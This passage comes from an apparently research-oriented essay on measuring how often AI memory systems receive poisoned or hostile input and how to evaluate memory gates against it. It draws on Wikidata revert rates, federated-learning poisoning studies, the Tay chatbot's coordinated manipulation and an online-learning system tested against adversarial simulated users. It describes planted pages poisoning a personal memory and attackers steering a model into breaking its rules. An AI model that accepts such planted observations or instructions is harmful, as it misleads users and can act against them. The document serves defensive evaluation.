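The 7.9% revert rate that Trokhymovych and colleagues give for their training data is almost entirely a product of their sampling, and does not measure how often people vandalise Wikidata. They kept every reverted edit and added five that were not reverted for each, which makes the rate one in six. Removing 57.7% of the reverted edits then lowers it to 7.8%.

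Comparisons within the data are more reliable. Editors reverted 29% of edits that changed an existing value and 11% of edits that added one. Sampling by outcome distorts both percentages but not their odds ratio, which is about 3.3. This gives some support for a memory gate that is more suspicious of an observation that contradicts a record than of one that fills a gap. Revert rates also differ by channel, which a single ε for a whole site would hide. In the data collected for *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which covers 47 languages, the revert rate was 28% for anonymous users and 7–8% for all users.

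How much hostile or mistaken text a memory receives depends on whether it receives every edit or reads the article at random moments. An average French Wikipedia article has 56 revisions, of which about three were later reverted. Suppose each of those three stood for an hour over ten years. A memory that receives every edit, as in a replay, would get hostile or mistaken text in 5.3% of its observations. A memory that reads at random moments would get it about once in 29,000 readings, or about once in 120 if just one of the three edits stood for a month. The rate for random readings therefore depends mostly on long-lived edits. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that about 35% of reverts on English Wikipedia took more than 30 minutes, so some bad edits do last a while.

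### A precedent from federated learning

Researchers in federated learning have already had to reconsider results that depended on an assumed share of hostile devices. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes. Research on these attacks commonly assumed that the attacker controlled around a fifth of the devices.

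Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that compromising 20% of devices was far beyond what an attacker could manage in a production system. With a billion phones, that would mean 200 million devices. They considered a tenth of a percent or less realistic, and at those shares, simple defences that took little computation kept the damage small. The earlier experiments were right about what happens at 20%, but they didn't justify the belief they had encouraged, that deployed systems were fragile.

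The same objection applies to some memory experiments. Zhang and Li made half of their candidate records false, and about a quarter of Metales and Grabenheinrich's mixed stream was lies. If real shares are closer to the web scan's, false rejections will outnumber blocked attacks, as in the earlier base-rate example.

But this precedent applies only partly to personal memory. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and a server that averages over a million phones dilutes the influence of any one phone. A personal memory may have only one or two sources for a fact. A single planted page can then be half of what the system has received about the user's city, even if only one in a million observations overall is hostile. Evaluators should report ε for each fact and channel as well as for the whole stream.

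### Tay and the trouble with averages

Attackers can also concentrate their effort in a short period. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from its conversations with people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote afterwards that a coordinated attack by a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had tested Tay before release and could also take reassurance from the long record of ordinary use of its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which already had some 40 million users.

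Tay is weak evidence about learning as such, because users got some of the worst messages by telling it to repeat their words. But it shows that hostile input can arrive all at once. Suppose a service has no attacks on 364 days of the year, and 30% of its observations are hostile on the remaining day. The yearly average is 0.08%. Going by that average, the gate in the worked example with h = 0.01 seems better left off, because it lowers accuracy by two points on a quiet day. On the day of the attack, however, it raises accuracy by 11 points and cuts the share of answers that give the attacker's value from 30% to 16%.

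Over the whole year, the gate still lowers average accuracy by almost two points. It is justified only if the attacker's answers on that one day would do enough harm to outweigh this loss, or if the gate becomes stricter when hostile input rises. To judge this, an operator needs logs of the average hostile share and of the highest share over an hour or a day, and for individual users.

### Learning from deployment feedback

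Some recent systems go beyond memory by updating the model's weights from feedback while it is in use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that sits behind an ordinary chat interface. The system saves each conversation with a reward, trains a small add-on to the model in the background, and loads the new version without stopping the service.

They tested it on 100 benchmark scenarios, in which the model had to follow the operator's rules while another model, acting as the user, tried to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The untrained model followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. Showing it examples from earlier scenarios gave 24.1%, and the best version of the training gave 75.2%. The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, and its average on later scenarios it hadn't yet seen was 61.2%.

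The result shows that a model can learn quickly from a stream of attacks, but the test used only simulated users, although the system is meant for live ones. All the simulated users were hostile, so the scores don't measure whether the model also became less willing to help honest users. The reward came from a program that checked the rules correctly and that the attacker couldn't influence. A deployed system would often have to learn from users' reactions, and the people who attacked Tay could have supplied those reactions as well as the attacks.

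### Testing on live traffic

No published study appears to compare a gated and an ungated memory on live users. Such a test could be run without exposing anyone to the ungated memory. Both memories receive every observation and write to separate stores, but users see only the answers produced with the gated one. Answers produced with the ungated memory go to a log, and that memory has no access to tools, so an instruction it wrongly accepted can't cause an email to be sent. The ungated store will contain everything the gate refused, including private information, and deletion requests must apply to both stores.

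To compare the two memories, reviewers need to check only the questions on which their answers differ. Suppose the answers differ on 300 of 10,000 questions, and the gated memory is right on 120 of these, the ungated one on 90, and neither on the rest. The gate has then raised accuracy by 30 answers in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.58 if the questions are independent.

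Parallel running can't remove one bias, which arises because users react only to the answers they see. If the gated memory gives the wrong city, the user corrects it and both memories receive the correction, but nobody corrects a mistake that only the silent memory makes. This gives the memory that answers an advantage. If the logs show that both are safe enough, the operator can remove this advantage by letting each memory answer a randomly chosen group of users.

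A random audit of the gate's refusals directly estimates how many true observations it turns away. Suppose the gate refuses 4,000 of a million observations in a month, and reviewers find that 150 of 200 randomly chosen refused observations were true. Then the gate wrongly refused about 3,000 observations, with a 95% range of roughly 2,700 to 3,200, and blocked about 1,000 attacks.

The audit of accepted observations is much less informative. If reviewers check 1,000 of them at random and find no attacks, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 of the 996,000 accepted. The gate might have stopped anywhere from a quarter of the attacks to all of them. Reviewers can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from channels with a history of abuse and from cases the gate nearly refused. They then have to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the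 estimate will be too high.

Reviewers also need a way to find out what was true. They can ask the user whether an address has changed, or wait for later evidence such as a delivery to the new address, but some cases will stay unresolved. When Trokhymovych and colleagues gave an experienced Wikidata editor 1,000 edits to judge, 755 remained after those marked "Not Sure" were removed. The researchers had sampled evenly across their models' risk scores, so the set contained more doubtful cases than ordinary traffic would. An audit should still report the share of unresolved cases instead of forcing a label on them.

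Finally, the operator can plant harmless observations with a unique mark, such as a page that names an invented tea as a test account's favourite. The mark shows whether the observation was stored, copied into other records, retrieved or repeated in an answer. Some of the planted observations should report true changes to the test account, to measure false rejections as well. If the gate stores none of 59 false observations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its acceptance rate for that kind of observation is 5%.

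These observations belong on test accounts and on pages that the operator owns. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* used only past edits to measure how long bad edits last on Wikipedia, because its researchers considered it unethical to insert malicious ones. The same reasoning applies to other people's websites and memories.

An operator can also use marked observations, planted in its logs, to estimate how many attacks its detector misses. If a scan of the logs finds 60% of the planted observations and 30 real attacks, the true number of attacks is probably nearer 50. This correction assumes real attacks are as easy to find as the planted observations. Attackers try to avoid detection, so 50 is more likely to be too low than too high.
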